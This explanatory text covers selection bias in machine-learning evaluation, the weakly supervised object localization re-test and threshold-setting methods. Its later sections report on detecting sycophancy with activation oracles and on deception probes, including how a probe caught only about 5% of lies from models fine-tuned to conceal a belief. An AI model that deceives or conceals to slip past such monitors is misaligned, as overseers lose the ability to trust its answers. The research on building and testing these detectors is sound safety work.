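**Settings of different quality.** The formula assumes that the settings are equally good. If one is clearly better than the rest, luck has less effect on which one is picked, and the bias is smaller. *Valuing Winners* (2026) reports this pattern in simulated experiments, where the bias was largest for small samples and near-ties. In the bird example with four thresholds, the two best had true accuracies of 66% and 60%. If two such thresholds were tied, the bias on 200 photographs would be about 1.9 points. With the six-point gap, it is only about 0.25 points, even if the errors are independent. The published 68% was two points too high, therefore, mostly because of ordinary sampling error. In the experiment by Viakhirev and colleagues,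 the 3.09 points would have been 5.15 if all eight configurations had been equally good.

**Clustered examples.** The formula for s treats the examples as independent. Suppose 200 test sentences come from 20 templates, ten from each, and results within a template have a correlation of 0.3. The variance is then 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 times as large, and s rises from 3.5 to 6.8 points. The bias also nearly doubles if the disagreements between settings cluster similarly. Resampling whole templates estimates s better than the formula does, and it also works for scores such as AUC.

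Some settings, such as the size of the hidden patches in HaS, require training a new network for each value. Two networks trained with the same setting differ a little, so picking the best run also inflates the score through chance differences in training. A larger test set does not reduce this effect. The 0.8 points calculated for ADL call for caution because they account only for the choice of test photographs.

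**Scores near the limit.** Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so a setting with a true accuracy of 96% can be overestimated by at most four points. In three of the comparisons by Viakhirev and colleagues, eight classifiers were all more than 95% accurate, and each was tested on eight examples. A calculation that assumed normally distributed scores predicted a bias of 7.6 to 7.9 points, but the actual bias was 2.1 to 2.4 points.

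**An unknown number of settings.** Researchers who adjust a method informally seldom know K. A rough guess is often good enough because m(K) grows so slowly. Tripling K from 30 to 90, for example, raises the bias on 200 images from 7.2 to about 8.7 points. But the number of test runs can be far below K. Ten yes-or-no choices, each made after looking at the latest score, take only eleven runs but could lead to any of 1,024 configurations. It is safer to count every configuration the team could have ended up with. In the invented audit, three patch sizes, 50 epochs, four thresholds and about 30 versions make up to 18,000 combinations. The upper limit on the bias in the 71% score is then about 14 points, or 4.5 if the scores have a correlation of 0.9.

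### Using a validation set many times

The derivation applies whether the data is called "test" or "validation". If a researcher compares thirty equally good settings on 200 validation photographs, the best validation score is too high by 7.2 points, or by 2.3 points if the settings' scores have a correlation of 0.9. Cawley and Talbot therefore warn against reporting a validation error that the researcher has already minimised.

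The score on a separate test set stays right on average, however many settings the researcher tried, because the test photographs played no part in the choice. Heavy use of a small validation set can still lead to a poor choice, but the test score will then be correspondingly low. In the 64-question experiment, the chosen configuration was on average only 0.44 points worse than the best one available, but its selection score was 3.09 points too high. Most of the error would therefore have come from reporting the selection score rather than from selecting on a small set.

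This protection lasts only as long as the test score doesn't influence any further choice. If the team dislikes the result, changes a setting, tests again and reports the better of the two scores, K is 2 for the test set as well. On 200 photographs, this inflates the reported score by up to 2.0 points if the errors are independent and up to 0.6 points if their correlation is 0.9. Each further attempt inflates it more.

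## Giving every method the same labelled images: the object localization re-test

The localization methods in the audit used different and mostly undeclared amounts of ground truth, so nobody could tell which made the best heatmaps. Choe and colleagues therefore re-ran CAM and its five successors, giving each the same labelled photographs and the same number of tuning attempts. They first had to explain why weakly supervised methods should be given any bounding boxes.

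### Why class labels do not show where an object ends

They treat a photograph as a collection of small patches, each showing one *cue*, such as a duck's head, a duck's foot, sky or water. The labeller records only whether the photograph contains a duck (Y = 1) or not (Y = 0). A classifier trained on many such photographs can learn p(Y = 1 | M), the probability that a photograph contains a duck given that one of its patches shows cue M. CAM's heatmap is roughly an estimate of this probability at each position.

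For a cue on the object (M_fg) and a cue in the background (M_bg), the *foreground-background posterior ratio* is

α = p(Y = 1 | M_fg) / p(Y = 1 | M_bg)

Choe and colleagues proved a lemma that when the scores are the exact probabilities, some threshold separates object from background perfectly if and only if this ratio, α, is at least 1 for every such pair of cues, ignoring pairs that have zero probability. If every object cue scores at least as high as every background cue, a threshold at the highest background score works, because exact ties have probability zero. Conversely, if some threshold works, every object cue scores at or above it and every background cue scores below it, so no ratio can be less than 1.

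In the duck example, with the invented scores of 0.6 for water and 0.5 for feet, α is 0.83 and no threshold works. Bayes' rule shows where such a ratio comes from:

α = [p(feet | duck) / p(water | duck)] ÷ [p(feet) / p(water)]

Suppose half of all patches come from duck photographs and the rest from photographs of geese and gulls. Feet fill 2% of the patches in both groups, while water fills 30% of the patches in the duck photographs and 20% in the others. These figures give the scores of 0.5 for feet and 0.6 for water. Feet score low because they are just as common in photographs without ducks. Their scarcity alone would not cause the problem. If only ducks had feet like these, a foot would prove that a duck was present, however rarely feet were visible.

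This suggests two remedies that need no boxes. Adding photographs of empty lakes until water fills 40% of the patches without ducks lowers water's score to 0.43 and raises α to 1.17. Collecting duck photographs in which feet fill 4% of the patches raises the score for feet to 0.67 and α to 1.11. Choe and colleagues recommend both as research directions. But whoever collects the photographs has to know which cues are misleading and fix every pair.

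Otherwise, they argue, some localization labels are unavoidable, and no WSOL method can locate the object correctly when α is below 1. This claim goes further than the lemma, which covers only methods that score a patch by how strongly it predicts the class. A method could also use other knowledge, for example that the parts of an object usually touch each other. Using boxes only to tune settings doesn't solve the problem either. A thousand boxes will help a researcher find the best compromise between losing the feet and keeping the lake, but no threshold can avoid both errors. The practical case for the protocol is stronger than the theoretical one. Researchers were already using boxes to choose settings, so the number of boxes should be fixed and declared.

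### Three sets of photographs and thirty tries

The protocol divides each dataset into three sets that share no images. *Train-weaksup* has only class labels and is used for training, *train-fullsup* also has boxes or outlines, and *test* is used for the final score.

| Dataset | Train-weaksup | Train-fullsup | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | about 1.2 million | 10,000 (10 per class) | photographs from ImageNet's validation set |
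| CUB (200 bird species) | 5,994 | 1,000 (5 per class) | 5,794 |
| OpenImages (100 classes) | 29,819 | 2,500 (25 per class) | 5,000 |

OpenImages is a large public collection of photographs with object outlines, called masks. Choe and colleagues added a subset of it because researchers had not yet had years to fit their methods to it. For ImageNet's fully labelled set, they used ImageNetV2, which other researchers had built as a fresh test set, and added 18,532 boxes to it.

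Choe and colleagues gathered the extra bird photographs from Flickr, removed duplicates of CUB photographs and kept only images that three people all accepted. They then dropped any photograph for which a trained classifier's confidence in the correct species was below 0.5. This filter was meant to match the original data, but it may have left photographs that are slightly easier than those in the test set.

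Researchers may use the fully labelled set for any purpose, including training, but may use the test set only for the final report. Even in this protocol, the declared number of labelled images for the OpenImages search differs between sources. It is five per class in the instructions that Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020) published with their code, and 25 in the later journal version.

For each method, dataset and type of network (VGG, Inception and ResNet), the team drew 30 random combinations of settings. They trained a network with each combination on the class labels, scored it on the fully labelled set and kept the best. The search covered 1,620 combinations across the six methods and took about 9,000 GPU hours. To reduce computation on ImageNet, they searched with a tenth of the training images.

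They drew each setting from its feasible range instead of a sensible one, because a sensible range already reflects earlier experiments. The learning rate, for example, ran from 0.00001, where the network hardly learns, to 1, where training breaks down. They trained every method for the same number of epochs with the same batch size, and took the final score from the last checkpoint.

Thirty tries per method search some methods more thoroughly than others. CAM has only two settings in this search, the learning rate and the resolution of the heatmap, while SPG has eight, including six thresholds for its object masks. Suppose half of each setting's range works well and the settings do not interact. A random draw for CAM then has a one in four chance of being good, so thirty draws will almost certainly include a good one. For SPG the chance is one in 256, so thirty draws have only an 11% chance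 of including a good one.

Real settings are not all equally important, so this exaggerates the handicap, but the test does favour CAM. Failed training runs add to the handicap, and on the bird images Choe and colleagues lost 43% of the runs for ACoL and 37% for SPG. But a method with eight settings is also harder for a user to tune, and a fair test should reflect that.

The protocol works only if settings that do well on the fully labelled photographs also do well on the test photographs. Choe and colleagues checked this by ranking the settings on each set and computing Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of settings in the same order in both rankings minus the share in the opposite order. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1. Across all 54 combinations of method, network and dataset, tau was between 0.867 and 1.000. At 0.867, about 93% of pairs are in the same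 order.

An earlier version of the experiment had given values as low as 0.407, for CutMix on the birds, which means that about 70% of pairs were in the same order in both rankings. Even the higher values should be read with some caution, because feasible ranges include many settings that perform very badly and are easy to place at the bottom of both rankings. A high tau is therefore weak evidence that the rankings agree on the order of the best few settings, and that order determines which one is selected.

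Choosing these settings on separate photographs removes the selection bias from them, and every method could gain from the same labels. The exception is the heatmap threshold for boxes, because the metric uses whichever threshold scores best on the test boxes. This is an oracle setting, although every method gets it.

### What remained of the published gains

Before the re-test, published results had risen from CAM's 49.4% to 62.3% on the birds, and from CAM's 43.6% to 48.7% on ImageNet. In those results, a photograph counts as correct only if the network gets both the class and the box right. The re-test gives the method the correct class and scores only localization, using boxes on ImageNet and masks on the other two datasets. Its scores can therefore be compared with each other but not directly with the published ones. Each figure below is an average over the three networks.

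| Method | ImageNet | CUB | OpenImages | Mean | Against CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM (2016) | 62.4 | 70.8 | 60.5 | 64.5 | – |
| HaS (2017) | 62.6 | 68.9 | 58.1 | 63.1 | −1.4 |
| ACoL (2018) | 61.2 | 65.3 | 56.3 | 60.8 | −3.7 |
| SPG (2018) | 62.2 | 69.4 | 59.5 | 63.6 | −0.9 |
| ADL (2019) | 61.7 | 69.6 | 57.2 | 62.7 | −1.8 |
| CutMix (2019) | 62.2 | 69.8 | 60.1 | 64.0 | −0.5 |
| Centre baseline | 48.9 | 55.9 | 46.7 | 50.5 | −14.0 |
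| Few-shot baseline | 65.6 | 85.0 | 66.4 | 72.3 | +7.8 |

All five successors averaged below CAM, the method they were designed to improve. Only one of their fifteen dataset averages is above CAM's (HaS on ImageNet, by 0.2 points). The detailed results compare each successor with CAM on every combination of network and dataset. The successors scored higher in ten of these 45 comparisons, none of them on OpenImages.

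Whether a successor beat CAM could depend on the network. On the bird images, four of the five successors beat CAM with ResNet, including HaS by 3.5 points and SPG by 3.1. With VGG, HaS lost to CAM by 4.2 points and SPG by 7.5. A team that tested HaS only with ResNet on birds could honestly have reported an improvement. Choe and colleagues found that papers after CAM rarely used the same pairs of network and dataset as each other, so readers had few chances to notice such reversals.

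The finding that no later method clearly improves on CAM is more reliable than the exact order of the methods. CutMix's deficit of 0.5 points is too small to show that it is worse than CAM, since retraining the networks could easily move an average by that much. Small changes to the evaluation also reorder the methods. With max normalisation of the heatmaps instead of min-max, CAM averaged 65.7, CutMix was 0.2 points ahead of it, and ACoL was 5.4 behind. In the original conference experiment, Choe and colleagues scored boxes at a single IoU cut-off and used the checkpoint that did best on the fully labelled set. HaS then led CAM by 0.2 points, and CutMix led it by 0.1. No later method beat CAM's average by more than 0.2 points in any version of the evaluation.

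The *centre baseline* shows what a method can score without any learning. It places the same round blob in the middle of every photograph and scores 50.5 points, because photographers tend to centre their subjects. CAM's 64.5 is 14 points higher. The journal version also tests GC-Net, a 2020 method that predicts a box or an ellipse directly. On ImageNet with the Inception network, GC-Net scored 48.3, slightly below the centre baseline.

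### What the choice of settings is worth

The 30 tries also show how much lower the score could be for a user who has no ground truth to tune on. With ResNet on the birds, Choe and colleagues found a standard deviation of 7.9 points between CAM's different settings, leaving out runs whose training failed. For the successors, it ranged from 3.3 points for CutMix to 11.9 for ACoL. After tuning, the standard deviation across the six methods was only about 3.3 points. So for most of the methods, changing the settings affected the score more than changing the method did.

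Choe and colleagues report that CAM with randomly chosen settings scored 45.0% on the bird photographs, against 54.4% for the centre baseline. Two thirds of the random settings did worse than that baseline. When they chose the settings on the fully labelled photographs, CAM scored 63.0% with the same type of network and the same metric. This 18-point gain over random settings depends on the labels and contains no selection bias from the settings.

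A real user without boxes would probably lose less than 18 points, because species labels are enough to rule out learning rates that stop the network from learning to recognize bird species at all. The 18 points measure the value of boxes to somebody who otherwise picks blindly from the whole feasible range.

Birds may be so hard to localize because every photograph contains one. Choe and colleagues suspect that a network that only has to tell birds apart relies on small distinguishing parts, and that adding photographs without birds would help. This matches the lemma, in which images of the background without the object lower the background's score.

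Choe and colleagues also looked at the settings that control how much CAM's successors hide. ACoL and ADL did better when they erased less, and ADL and HaS did better when they hid regions less often, so these methods worked best when they behaved most like plain CAM. For someone with no localization labels, the researchers recommend CAM because it has few settings to get wrong.

### Heatmaps designed to explain

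The same test can also rank CAM against other explanation methods that researchers seldom score on localization. The simplest is the *input gradient*, which measures how much the class score would change if a pixel changed slightly. *Guided backpropagation* computes this gradient but discards negative signals as it traces the score back to the pixels. *Integrated gradients* averages the gradient over progressively darker versions of the photograph, down to black, and *SmoothGrad* averages it over copies with added noise.

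Choe and colleagues ran these methods on OpenImages, using the same trained networks as for CAM. Plain gradients scored 54.8 on average, guided backpropagation 54.2, integrated gradients 57.5 and CAM 60.5. They report an average of 44.4 for SmoothGrad, although its scores on the three networks average 45.7. Both figures are below the centre baseline's 46.7, so SmoothGrad maps located objects less well than a blob placed at the centre of every image.

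These methods also have settings. The team tried several amounts of blurring on the fully labelled photographs and found that more blurring raised the scores until the gain levelled off, so they used heavy blurring in the final comparison. Blurring spreads a few bright pixels over the whole object, which raises the score on a metric that rewards covering the object, but it doesn't make the map a better account of which pixels the network used. The ranking is therefore evidence about how well the methods outline objects, and it gives a researcher who wants faithful explanations no reason to pick CAM over integrated gradients.

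### Training on the boxes instead

If every method may consult 1,000 bird photographs labelled with boxes, a researcher could also train on them. Choe and colleagues did this with a *few-shot baseline*, an ordinary convolutional network whose last layer scores each position for belonging to an object. Where only boxes were available, they treated all pixels inside a box as object and all others as background. They held back 20% of the labelled photographs to choose the learning rate and resolution, then trained the final network on all the labelled photographs.

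This simple few-shot baseline averaged 72.3, which was 7.8 points more than CAM with the same labels. Its advantage was 3.2 points on ImageNet, 5.9 on OpenImages and 14.2 on the birds. The advantage depended heavily on the type of network. With VGG on the birds, for example, the baseline scored 76.6 and ADL scored 77.3.

It did not need all the labels either. With ResNet, one labelled photograph per class was enough to beat CAM on the birds and on OpenImages, and three per class, or 3,000 photographs in total, were enough on ImageNet. The 200 bird species look similar, so one photograph of each in effect gives the network 200 examples of one kind of object.

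Using 1,000 boxes to choose CAM's settings produces a worse bird locator than training a network on them. Researchers who tune a WSOL method on boxes should therefore compare it with a network trained on the same boxes, not just with an untuned CAM.

The comparison does not show that class labels are useless. The few-shot network learns to find whatever stands out as an object, with no input specifying the class. That is enough on these benchmarks because each photograph has one class of interest, and Choe and colleagues had removed OpenImages photographs with several labels. In a photograph of a dog beside a bicycle, the user would have no way to specify which one the network should find. Choe and colleagues did not test a method that trains on both kinds of label, though they propose it as the next task for the field.

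### How much of the lost gain was due to tuning

Choe and colleagues name four differences between their experiment and the earlier papers: unequal use of labels, the metric, the treatment of normalisation and thresholds, and the length and batch size of training. They changed all four together, so the re-test does not prove that the successors owed their published gains to tuning on test boxes. The contribution of each change can't be determined from the results, though several of their figures give an idea of the sizes.

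Earlier papers mostly counted a localization as correct only if both the class and the box were right, so a better classifier could look like a better locator. In the re-test, HaS classified 2.8 points more photographs correctly than CAM on average, and ACoL 2.3 points more, although both were worse than CAM at localization. When the team reproduced the older measurements with VGG on the birds, HaS beat CAM by 9.8 points on class and box together, but by 5.1 on the box alone.

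Changing the localization metric also affects how methods compare. With the same network and bird images, HaS beat CAM by 5.2 points in the conference experiment. The lead fell to zero when Choe and colleagues averaged the box score over three IoU cut-offs and used the last checkpoint. With the journal version's masks, HaS was 4.2 points behind. The team chose settings on the same 1,000 additional bird images each time, so unequal access to labels cannot explain a swing of more than nine points.

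In Choe and colleagues' experiments, changing the number of epochs and the batch size moved localization accuracy by about ten points. The clearest case is ADL with VGG on the bird images. Its published accuracy for getting both the class and the box right was 52.4%, but the re-run gave 39.2%. The team attributes the fall to shorter training, which left the network worse at classifying birds. On the box alone, ADL still beat CAM in the re-run, by 75.6% to 71.1%. An auditor who saw only the fall in combined accuracy might easily have blamed tuning on the test set.

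Methods spread their heatmap values differently, so a fixed threshold suits some better than others. For one duck photograph, Choe and colleagues found that the best threshold was 0.15 for CAM, 0.25 for HaS and 0.35 for ACoL. When researchers pick the threshold using the test images' bounding boxes, they are also tuning on evaluation labels.

Some published gains disappeared even when the metric ignored classification errors. On ImageNet, with a GoogLeNet network, earlier papers reported localization scores of 58.7% for CAM, 60.6% for HaS and 63.0% for ACoL. In the conference re-test, with the related Inception network, HaS was only 0.1 points ahead of CAM and ACoL was 0.7 points behind. The metric and its IoU cut-off of 0.5 were the same in both cases, so the loss of ACoL's 4.3-point lead must come from thresholds, label use, training, the change of network or some mixture of them.

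To isolate the effect of label use, an experiment must change only where the tuning boxes come from. The experiment by Murtaza and colleagues on the bird dataset comes closest. ADL's lead over CAM shrank from 6.2 to 3.5 points when they stopped choosing settings on the test boxes. On that evidence, tuning on the test set accounts for a few points of ADL's advantage on one dataset. The other causes are also needed to explain the larger falls.

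### The protocol in later work

Researchers still use the benchmark. *Learning from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance* (2026) evaluates its bird localization with the team's code and their revised box metric. In *TriLite*, Sabaghi and Oramas (2026) say that virtually all later studies have adopted the benchmark datasets as the standard. Their method trains a small localization module on top of DINOv2, a large network that had learned from 142 million images without human labels and that they leave unchanged. When given the class, TriLite puts a correct box on 98.5% of the birds and 77.9% of the ImageNet photographs.

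Tuning can't explain scores this high. They also show how a method can avoid the duck problem without boxes, since a network trained on so many other images can supply information about objects that the class labels don't contain. When Sabaghi and Oramas replaced DINOv2 with a network trained on ImageNet's class labels, the ImageNet score fell from 77.9% to 71.7%, while the bird score fell only to 95.1%.

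The comparison with CAM is less careful. *TriLite* reports 55.1% for CAM with VGG on the birds, but Choe and colleagues got 71.1% from CAM with VGG at the same IoU cut-off, after tuning its settings on the additional birds and using its best threshold. About 16 of the 43 points between CAM and TriLite may therefore come from an untuned baseline. Sabaghi and Oramas also chose the weight of one training loss by grid search "on the validation set" and used validation performance to decide when to stop training. They list separate validation images only for OpenImages, so an auditor would have to check the code to see which images they used for birds and ImageNet.

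It is much easier to check whether a method was tuned on evaluation labels when the paper states which labels each stage used. In *What Frame-Level Labels Can and Cannot Do for Small-UAV Point Detection*, Son, Choi and colleagues (2026) train a network to find small drones in thermal video, using labels that record only whether a drone is present. They list every stage of the method and state whether it used the drones' positions. Training, checkpoint selection and threshold selection did not, while evaluation and "diagnostics during development" did.

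In preliminary experiments, Son and colleagues used boxes to choose which network layer to read the positions from. The third block of layers was better at locating drones and the fourth was better at telling whether a frame contained one, so someone with only presence labels would have had reason to choose the fourth.

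## Choosing a threshold or scoring without one

In the localization re-test, Choe and colleagues scored each method's boxes at the threshold that worked best for that method on the test photographs. They did this because the usual alternative, using one fixed threshold for every method, can raise a method's score when its heatmap is rescaled, even if it finds the object no better.

### Same ranking, different boxes

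In a made-up example, a strip of eight cells runs across a photograph. The first five cells show a bird, from head to tail, and the last three show the branch behind it. One method gives the cells the values 1, 0.49, 0.25, 0.16, 0.09, 0.04, 0.01 and 0. Another gives their square roots, which are 1, 0.7, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. The second heatmap is flatter but adds no information, because both rank the cells in the same order.

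| Threshold | Peaked map: cells kept | IoU | Flat map: cells kept | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5 | 1.00 | 7 | 0.71 |
| 0.30 | 2 | 0.40 | 5 | 1.00 |
| Best for each map | 5 | 1.00 | 5 | 1.00 |

At a threshold of 0.30, taking square roots changes a miss into a perfect hit. At 0.05, the peaked map scores higher instead. Normalising the maps does not help, since both already run from 0 to 1. The difference disappears if a researcher uses each map's best threshold or compares the maps at thresholds that mark equal areas.

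Real heatmaps differ in the same way. Choe and colleagues plotted box accuracy against the threshold for all six methods on the birds and on ImageNet. The best threshold varied greatly between datasets and networks, but the methods scored similarly at their best thresholds. ADL tended to produce flatter maps than the other methods, and maps for OpenImages were more peaked than those for the other datasets. In the duck photograph, CAM's map was concentrated on the face, while HaS's and ACoL's spread over the body. The best achievable boxes differed much less than the maps.

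CAM's successors all spread the heatmap, so they are especially likely to benefit from a fixed threshold, even if background values rise along with object values and the ranking of pixels stays the same.

### Scores that use every threshold, or the best one

Where object outlines are available, Choe and colleagues avoid choosing a threshold by using *pixel average precision* (PxAP). At a threshold τ, it starts from two quantities:

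precision(τ) = object pixels scoring at least τ / all pixels scoring at least τ

recall(τ) = object pixels scoring at least τ / all object pixels

The threshold then moves down from the highest value to the lowest, and the score adds up the precision at each step, weighted by how much of the object that step has added:

PxAP = Σₗ precision(τₗ) × [recall(τₗ) − recall(τₗ₋₁)]

Suppose an object has three pixels, and the heatmap ranks them first, second and fourth. Precision is 1 at the first two ranks and 3/4 at the fourth, so PxAP is (1 + 1 + 0.75) / 3 = 0.92. Both maps of the bird strip score 1, because every bird cell ranks above every branch cell. A map of random values scores roughly the share of pixels that belong to objects, so the same PxAP means less on photographs with large objects.

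Choe and colleagues calculate PxAP for each class by ranking the pixels of all its photographs together, then average over the classes. Applying the same increasing function to every map does not change the ranking, but normalising each photograph's map separately can. With VGG on the birds, CutMix was 2.1 points behind CAM under min-max normalisation and 3.3 points ahead under max normalisation. Researchers who use PxAP therefore do not have to choose a threshold, but they still have to state how they normalised the maps.

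Many datasets have only boxes, and for these Choe and colleagues use *MaxBoxAccV2*. They draw the tightest box around every connected patch above the threshold, and count a photograph as correct if the best of these boxes reaches a required IoU, called δ. BoxAccV2(τ, δ) is the share of correct photographs. The score takes the best threshold at each of three levels of δ and averages the results:

MaxBoxAccV2 = ⅓ × [max over τ of BoxAccV2(τ, 0.3) + max over τ of BoxAccV2(τ, 0.5) + max over τ of BoxAccV2(τ, 0.7)]

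The conference version, MaxBoxAcc, used only the 0.5 level and only the largest patch. Murtaza and colleagues point out that a single level is crude because a box with an IoU of 50.1% counts as much as a perfect one, and they recommend also reporting the average IoU. On the bird images, the 2023 method SAT got 92.1% of boxes right at the 0.5 level, but its average IoU was 73.7%.

MaxBoxAccV2 is more lenient than its name suggests, because it may use a different threshold at each of the three levels. Suppose a threshold of 0.2 gives accuracies of 90%, 68% and 25% at the three levels, and 0.35 gives 84%, 70% and 38%. The score is (90 + 70 + 38) / 3 = 66%, although neither threshold alone averages more than 64%. The metric also uses the true box to decide which of several predicted boxes to count, whereas a user whose heatmap breaks into four patches has to guess which one is right.

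Averaging accuracy over all thresholds has the same problem as using a fixed threshold. If the threshold moves evenly from 0 to 1, the peaked map of the bird strip has an average IoU of 0.39 and the flat map 0.53, although they rank the cells identically.

*Region-CAM* (2025) reports results both ways. Its method sums gradients from several layers of the network, then averages the result within regions of similar pixels, which spreads high values over the object. The scores below are the percentage of ImageNet validation photographs for which both the predicted class and the box are correct.

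| Method | At a fixed threshold | Average over thresholds from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 43.6 | 26.6 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 45.4 | 28.9 |
| LayerCAM | 47.2 | 27.3 |
| Region-CAM | 51.7 | 35.5 |

The other three are earlier relatives of CAM that weight the feature maps by gradients. Their fixed-threshold scores come from earlier work, while Region-CAM's score uses a threshold of 35% of the maximum. LayerCAM beats Grad-CAM++ in the first column and loses to it in the second. The paper's explanation, given for a related experiment on outlining objects, is that LayerCAM leaves only a few pixels with high values, so its results fall quickly as the threshold rises.

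In that outlining experiment, Region-CAM led LayerCAM by 6.1 points when each method had its best threshold and by 11.8 points on the average over thresholds. The larger lead is probably due in part to Region-CAM's flatter maps. The smaller lead is better evidence that the maps themselves are better, because each method had the threshold that suited it. The average is still useful in practice for measuring how much a user would lose by setting the threshold carelessly.

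### Is the map good, or will the tool work?

Murtaza and colleagues object that MaxBoxAcc and its successor overstate what a method can do in practice because they use the test boxes to choose the threshold. The objection does not apply to PxAP, which uses the outlines for scoring without choosing a threshold.

The defence of the practice is that every method gets the same help, and that the aim is to compare the heatmaps, not to forecast a user's results. We can check this defence against Murtaza and colleagues' own experiments. They selected networks using boxes on the 1,000 extra bird photographs, then set the threshold using either those same boxes or the test boxes. The figures are the percentage of test birds with a correct box at an IoU of 0.5.

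| Method | Threshold from test boxes | Threshold from validation boxes | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 70.4 | 69.2 | 1.2 |
| HaS | 75.5 | 74.7 | 0.8 |
| ACoL | 74.6 | 73.5 | 1.1 |
| ADL | 75.8 | 72.7 | 3.1 |
| SAT | 91.3 | 90.9 | 0.5 |

On ImageNet, the same five methods lost between 0.1 and 0.7 points. The oracle threshold adds little for most methods, but it helps some more than others. ADL is ahead of HaS and ACoL in the first column and behind both in the second. ADL's loss may not be typical, since another ADL network, selected on the test boxes, lost only 0.4 points from the same change. Still, a difference of a point or two in MaxBoxAccV2 can't establish which method will perform better in use.

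PxAP and MaxBoxAccV2 show whether a heatmap separates the object from its surroundings, so they are suited to comparing ways of making heatmaps. Accuracy at a threshold fixed without the test labels shows whether the tool will work in actual use. In that case, the rule for setting the threshold is part of the method, so a method with good heatmaps and a bad rule should score low.

A fixed threshold can also make a good detector look useless. An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to read another model's activations and answer questions about them in words. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tested whether an oracle could detect sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Its accuracy was 0.50, no better than chance, but its AUC was 0.83.

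The oracle scores the words "Yes" and "No" and answers with whichever scores higher, so its default threshold is zero on the "Yes" score minus the "No" score. This oracle tended to answer "No" whatever the question. If the difference were typically −3 for sycophantic answers and −5 for honest ones (invented figures), the oracle would answer "No" for both groups, but a threshold of −4 would separate them well.

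Bauer and colleagues recommend AUC as the default for yes-or-no questions, partly because it changes less with the wording of the question. AUC is a good way to find out whether the oracle has picked up the information, but someone who asks the oracle a question and reads the reply still gets an accuracy of 0.50. To benefit from the 0.83, they would need to look at the underlying scores and find a better threshold.

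### Three ways to fix an operating threshold

**Labelled validation data.** The simplest rule is to take the threshold that works best on a labelled validation set. Murtaza and colleagues found that this performs almost as well as the oracle threshold, but it still depends on labels. To reduce that dependence, they propose replacing the hand-drawn boxes with machine-made ones.

*Otsu's method* sets a threshold for each heatmap from that heatmap's pixel values alone, so it needs no labels. It tries every possible threshold, splitting the pixels into a bright group and a dim group each time. It then adds the variances within the two groups, weighted by group size, and keeps the threshold with the smallest total, which makes the values within the groups as uniform as possible.

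On the peaked bird strip, keeping the two brightest cells gives a total of 0.022, while the correct split after the fifth cell gives 0.068. Otsu's method picks the lower total, so it keeps two cells, for an IoU of 0.40. It also keeps two cells on the flat strip, so neither map gains an advantage here, but it finds the edge of the bright head instead of the edge of the bird. Murtaza and colleagues criticise the method for ignoring how the pixels relate to each other in the image.

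Their results suggest that the loss can be very large. When they selected networks by classification accuracy, CAM located 67.0% of the test birds with the oracle threshold and 33.0% with what appears to be Otsu's threshold, though they do not explicitly label the thresholds in that comparison. On ImageNet, the same change lowered the score of TS-CAM, a 2021 method built on a transformer network, from 56.4% to 6.5%, but lowered SAT's only from 64.9% to 64.6%.

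Otsu's method also worked well on heatmaps from CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions from the internet. Its average IoU on the extra bird photographs was 68.8%, compared with 69.6% for a search over 1,000 thresholds. This is probably because some maps have a bright object and a dark background with little in between, so their pixels fall into two distinct groups, as Otsu's method assumes. A researcher can check this without labels by plotting the distribution of pixel values in a few maps. A single peak with a long tail suggests that the method is unsuitable.

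For many detectors, examples that lack the property are easy to collect, but examples that have it are hard to find. A researcher can then set the threshold using **negative examples only**, by scoring them and choosing the threshold that a fixed share of them, say 1%, exceeds. With 1,000 negatives, that threshold depends on the ten highest scores, and the true false-alarm rate has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points. The method does not suit heatmaps normalised photograph by photograph, because every map then reaches 1, even if the photograph lacks the property.

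Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) used this approach for a probe that detects deception in a language model. They set the threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate on ordinary chat and reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers. Cooney, Africa and Irving repeated the work in *Did you lie?* (2026) and found a mistake in the released code. The probe's score for an answer is the average over its tokens (the words and word pieces the model processes), so the threshold should be the score that 1% of ordinary answers exceed. Instead, the code pooled the tokens of all the answers and used the value that 1% of tokens exceeded.

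With the threshold corrected, the same probe's detection rate on a set of role-play scenarios fell from 96% to 73.2%. The corrected threshold must have been higher, since fewer deceptive answers passed it, so the original had flagged more than 1% of ordinary answers. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had themselves warned that the threshold was unstable and that small changes, such as using a different layer, could greatly alter the share of deception caught.

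A threshold set on negatives must also work on new kinds of positives. Cooney and colleagues set several detectors to a 1% alarm rate on ordinary chat, then tested them on models told to lie and on models fine-tuned to conceal something, such as a belief about the user's gender. They measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, where chance is 0.5. The first probe below follows the 2025 design. The second reads the model's activations as it answers a follow-up question about whether it has just lied. The figures are medians over the models tested.

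| Detector | Balanced accuracy, told to lie | AUC, told to lie | Balanced accuracy, trained to conceal | AUC, trained to conceal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Follow-up question | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

On the models trained to conceal, the two probes rank answers equally well, but at the thresholds set on ordinary chat the first is barely better than chance, with a balanced accuracy of 0.52. If its false-alarm rate stayed at 1%, it caught about 5% of the lies. Its AUC also fell, from 0.91 to 0.75, so a bad threshold is at most part of the explanation. A lower threshold might recover some of the lost accuracy, but finding the best one would take labelled lies from models trained to conceal, which an auditor looking for an unknown lie doesn't have.

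## Choosing settings when no ground truth is available

Users of weakly supervised localization often have photographs, species names and a classifier but no bounding boxes, and they still have to pick a learning rate, a stopping point and a threshold. Choe and colleagues chose these settings using validation photographs with bounding boxes. Murtaza and colleagues point out that ten such photographs per class comes to 10,000 for ImageNet. They measured what a user loses without boxes, and tested whether machine-made boxes could replace hand-drawn ones.

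### Class accuracy picks the wrong network

Species names are enough to select the network that identifies the most validation birds correctly. That network comes from near the end of training, when CAM's localization has already declined.

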